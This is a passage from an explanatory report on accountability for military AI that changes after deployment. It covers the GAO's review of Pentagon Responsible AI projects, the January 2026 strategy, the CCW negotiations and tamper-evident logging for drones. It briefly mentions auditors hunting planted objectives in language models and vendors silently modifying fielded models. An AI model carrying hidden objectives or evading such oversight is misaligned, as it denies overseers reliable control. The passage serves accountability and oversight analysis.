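Both chambers of Congress have also drafted rules for the next defence act. The House version would give the Pentagon a year to revise its policy and would require procedures to identify the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending a use of force. Those procedures would identify the colonel at the river, but they might not identify the person who loaded version 8, whom an investigator would most need to question. The Senate version is much more detailed, but it does not directly address waivers.

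### Ten AI projects at the Pentagon

A rule that requires retesting achieves little without the staff or instructions to carry it out. On 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of how the Pentagon applies its own guidance on AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that the department calls its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy "Responsible AI". A memo from May 2021 divided this approach into six tenets, which cover matters such as oversight, verification and real-time monitoring.

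GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each, and one official answered for each project. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists the ten as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defence agencies. The projects ranged from automatic target recognition to AI agents, so not all of them were weapons.

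| What GAO asked about | Answers for the ten projects |
|---|---|
| Risks in operational use | Six teams had identified some, four had not |
| Requirements that matched the Responsible AI tenets | Four officials said there were none |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | Seven said it would happen, three did not know |
| Oversight bodies in guidance | Nine parts of the department had set them up or begun to |
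| Oversight activities in guidance | Seven had taken steps |

NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) led with the less flattering answers, but the numbers need careful interpretation. A team that has identified risks is doing its job, and the four that found none may have looked less carefully. The projects without matching requirements did not break a rule. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo, "so it's not a department instruction", although the department had signalled that staff should follow them. She also said that some projects were at an early stage.

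The missing requirements are still a concern because a system's builders have to deliver only what the requirements specify. If nobody asks at the start for logs that record the model's version, engineers may have to redesign the system to add them later. The answers most relevant to systems that change were about monitoring. Three officials could not say whether anyone would keep checking their system's outputs once it was in use. Without such checks, people would probably discover a fault like the one in version 8 only after an attack.

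The survey cannot show how common these problems are. The Pentagon had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026, and EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that officials thought the true number was probably higher. GAO reviewed ten, fewer than 3 percent of the total, and warns against generalising from them. Even if it had drawn the ten at random, three "don't know" answers would be consistent with a true share of about 7 to 65 percent. The officials were also describing their own work, so their answers may have been more favourable.

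GAO's findings on staffing do not depend on the sample. In 2023 the Pentagon authorised ten posts for its Responsible AI work, including one for an ethicist. By February 2026 it had filled three, and officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was reorganising. The council that coordinates the work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that officials from four parts of the department ran into problems in those months that they could have solved better together. The Air Force, for example, was building its own oversight and had trouble finding out what others did. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were unfinished.

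The Pentagon accepted both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staff shortage. It had done neither by 22 October, only eight days after the report came out.

### What "responsible" came to mean in January 2026

The officials answered GAO's questions between June and August 2025, so their answers do not reflect the effect of the strategy Hegseth issued in January 2026. That strategy called for an "AI-first" fighting force and changed what the department means by Responsible AI.

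Until then, the idea had been that soldiers adopt a system faster if they have grounds to trust it, so safety work would also speed up adoption. According to GAO, the new strategy added that Responsible AI means using models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". A usage policy is a supplier's list of things customers may not do with its model. The term "Responsible AI", which had mostly described the department's own duties, after January also described a freedom the department demanded from its suppliers.

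A decent argument for the change is that an elected government, unlike a software company, answers to voters and courts for how it fights. A supplier that could forbid a use in the middle of a battle would also be a danger in itself. The disagreement soon became practical when the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out over contract terms in February. The department has since labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic is challenging the label in court.

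However, a usage policy can also contain a technical warning. A supplier may forbid customers to use a model for choosing targets partly because nobody has tested it for that. The Pentagon can reject the prohibition and still need the warning, since its own directive and any weapons review are supposed to catch untested performance. A contract could let the military decide on uses and require the supplier to state in writing what it has and has not tested.

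Basumallik and colleagues quote a blunter sentence from the strategy: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth repeated the idea in a speech at SpaceX that month. This unusually clear statement of intent makes accountability easier in one respect, because the person at the top has put in writing that he accepts a risk. But it would be little help to a prosecutor in the case of the two farmers. Proving that someone was reckless would require showing that they knew of the particular danger from version 8, which a general preference for speed does not show.

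### What states agreed in September 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that regulates arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal. In 2019 their group of experts agreed on guiding principles, under which humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". States should consider this across a weapon's entire life cycle, and assess risks when they design, test and deploy it. The principles are not binding, but they are broad enough to cover an update to a weapon already in service.

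On 4 September 2026 the same group adopted a report with "a set of elements of an instrument". The report characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons and technological components "operating together". Together, these must be able to identify, select and engage a target in a way that causes loss of life, without intervention by an operator.

This wording contains nothing about learning. It covers both a drone that retrains itself in flight and a drone whose software never changes, provided that each can find and kill without an operator. It is roughly the broad kind of definition Lundgren and Wood prefer, and it is much broader than the Chinese one. But the characterisation alone puts no special duty on anyone who fields a weapon that adapts after activation.

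The group also removed the word "integrated", which earlier drafts had used in "integrated combination" and later in "functionally integrated" components. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post by the lawyer Aurel Sari on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, explains that under those drafts, a component belonged to the weapon only if the weapon needed it to work. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without the data, so the station was not part of the weapon. The group's chair said that the new phrase means the same as the old one and only avoids terms that delegations understood differently. Sari doubts this, because things can operate together without anyone having designed them to.

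Sari describes a network in which one sensor spots a possible target, a computer elsewhere confirms it and a third unit fires. The units' roles may change from one hour to the next, so nobody can say in advance exactly what the weapon consists of. The new wording, read literally, might cover any sensor or computer that could contribute to an attack, and EJIL: Talk! raises the possibility that states would then have to review all of these under article 36. It is unclear whether the group meant this.

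The wider reading has an advantage for weapons that change. Suppose the river drones received their recogniser's results from a server 300 kilometres away instead of carrying the recogniser on board. An engineer could then make the drones attack tractors by updating the server, and a review limited to the drones would miss the change. But under the wider reading, lawyers would have far more software to review, and would have to decide which parts of a changing network affect the choice of targets.

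### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The convention's members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to turn this work into a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, according to Jurist, a legal news service. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. They argued that the existing laws of war were not written with automated targeting decisions in mind. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and said existing law already governs these weapons.

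Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed on the last night. The treaty's supporters had wanted to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon this had become a "framework protocol", which few delegates seemed able to explain, and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the draft called on states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

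The group of experts now has a mandate to draft an instrument by consensus during 2027 and 2028. States will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Løvold, who is openly critical, calls the process non-committal and thinks states that want a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere. The article's headline blames both countries, but almost all the refusals in its account of the final hours come from Russia.

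The lost words matter for weapons that learn. Russia is right that existing law already requires a weapon that soldiers can direct at a military target, but that law does not set how far a recogniser may change before someone tests it again, or who must approve the new version. A text that only restates the law would leave each government to decide both. A rule against fielding a weapon whose targets can change after its last test would be a prohibition, and states no longer have an agreed instruction to write prohibitions. The mandate does not forbid them from writing one, but either Russia or the United States could block it.

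### Civilian tools for secret weapons

Until at least 2028, a military's own rules will mainly determine what records it keeps on weapons that change. Some civilian methods would work for these weapons with little modification, but others depend on conditions that don't exist in war.

An army cannot publish a model card for its target recogniser, because the enemy would read it, but it can make a cryptographic commitment to each version without revealing anything about the file. If the team had lodged commitments to versions 7 and 8, investigators could be sure that nobody had swapped the files after the farmers died. The army might not want to publish the commitments, because the enemy could infer from a sudden run of new ones that its nets had stopped working. The army could instead give them to an inspector outside the chain of command.

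A reward report could be secret too, as long as someone with clearance reads it and has the power to stop a launch. But some places currently lack even basic tools. Bot Mutiny notes that the Marine Corps told GAO that Responsible AI tools were not available in its classified environment. The people working on the most sensitive systems may therefore have the least help documenting them.

Lost communications cause more trouble. OpenAI could watch complaints about GPT-4o arrive and withdraw the model within days, but nobody can watch a drone whose radio the enemy is jamming. Its log has to wait until it comes home, and by then the people holding the log may have something to hide. Engineers can limit the opportunity by chaining the entries together. Let e<sub>t</sub> be entry number t and H a function that turns any data into a short code that nobody can forge. The drone computes

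$$h_t = H(h_{t-1}, e_t)$$

so that each code depends on the whole log up to that point. The starting code, h<sub>0</sub>, comes from the version of the software that the army committed to before launch. Suppose the drone gets two seconds of radio contact at 14:05, after 40 entries, and sends only h<sub>40</sub>. Nobody can later alter any of those 40 entries without producing a different code. If the drone attacks the tractor at 14:20 and lands at 15:00, however, whoever recovers it could still rewrite the entries about the attack. The army would want the drone to send another code as soon as it regained contact, and two people from different units to copy the log at landing. If the enemy shoots the drone down, the army can still prove which software it had sealed before launch, but not what the drone saw before it fired.

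A change control plan of the kind that the FDA approves would suit an army that retrains its recognisers between missions. The plan could list the expected changes, such as new vehicle types and new camouflage, and limit the errors on civilian vehicles for each. A sealed set of test pictures would have to include civilian vehicles altered in the same ways as the enemy's. The Pentagon, however, commissions, approves and uses its own weapons and can waive its own review, whereas the FDA does not make the devices it approves. An enemy would also adapt to defeat the recogniser, a problem that a program reading X-rays of children's wrists does not face. The plan would need an emergency route for changes that nobody had foreseen. An unlisted update might run for three days on a named officer's signature, with a written note of what the team had not tested. In the river example, the note would have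 told the colonel that nobody had tried version 8 on covered farm vehicles.

Review is hardest when suppliers update their own models, because the army may not know what changed or even that anything did. An Air Force official told GAO that industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. The president's June memorandum addresses part of this problem by requiring agencies to guarantee, by contract or otherwise, that no vendor can modify a fielded system without federal knowledge and approval, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to the US government. Engineers can enforce this by building drones that run only files whose code matches the approved one.

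Preventing silent updates does not explain what an announced update changes. Auditors who searched for planted objectives in language models relied heavily on the training data, which a military that buys only the finished model will not have. Its contract would have to provide access to that data, copies of earlier versions and a description of each change. The EU's new duties on suppliers to share documentation would not help, because they do not cover systems made only for military use.

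Congress has ordered the Pentagon to develop, by June 2027, a standard way of assessing the AI models it uses, and to assess its major systems by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues note that a major system is one with at least 500 users a year within the department. A recogniser on a few dozen drones could have far fewer users than an office chatbot and never reach that threshold. In a separate review, GAO found that the department's policies did not require staff to collect lessons from their AI purchases, including which contract terms on data rights or testing had worked. If one purchasing office won the right to inspect a supplier's training data, other offices might never learn that they could ask for the same right.
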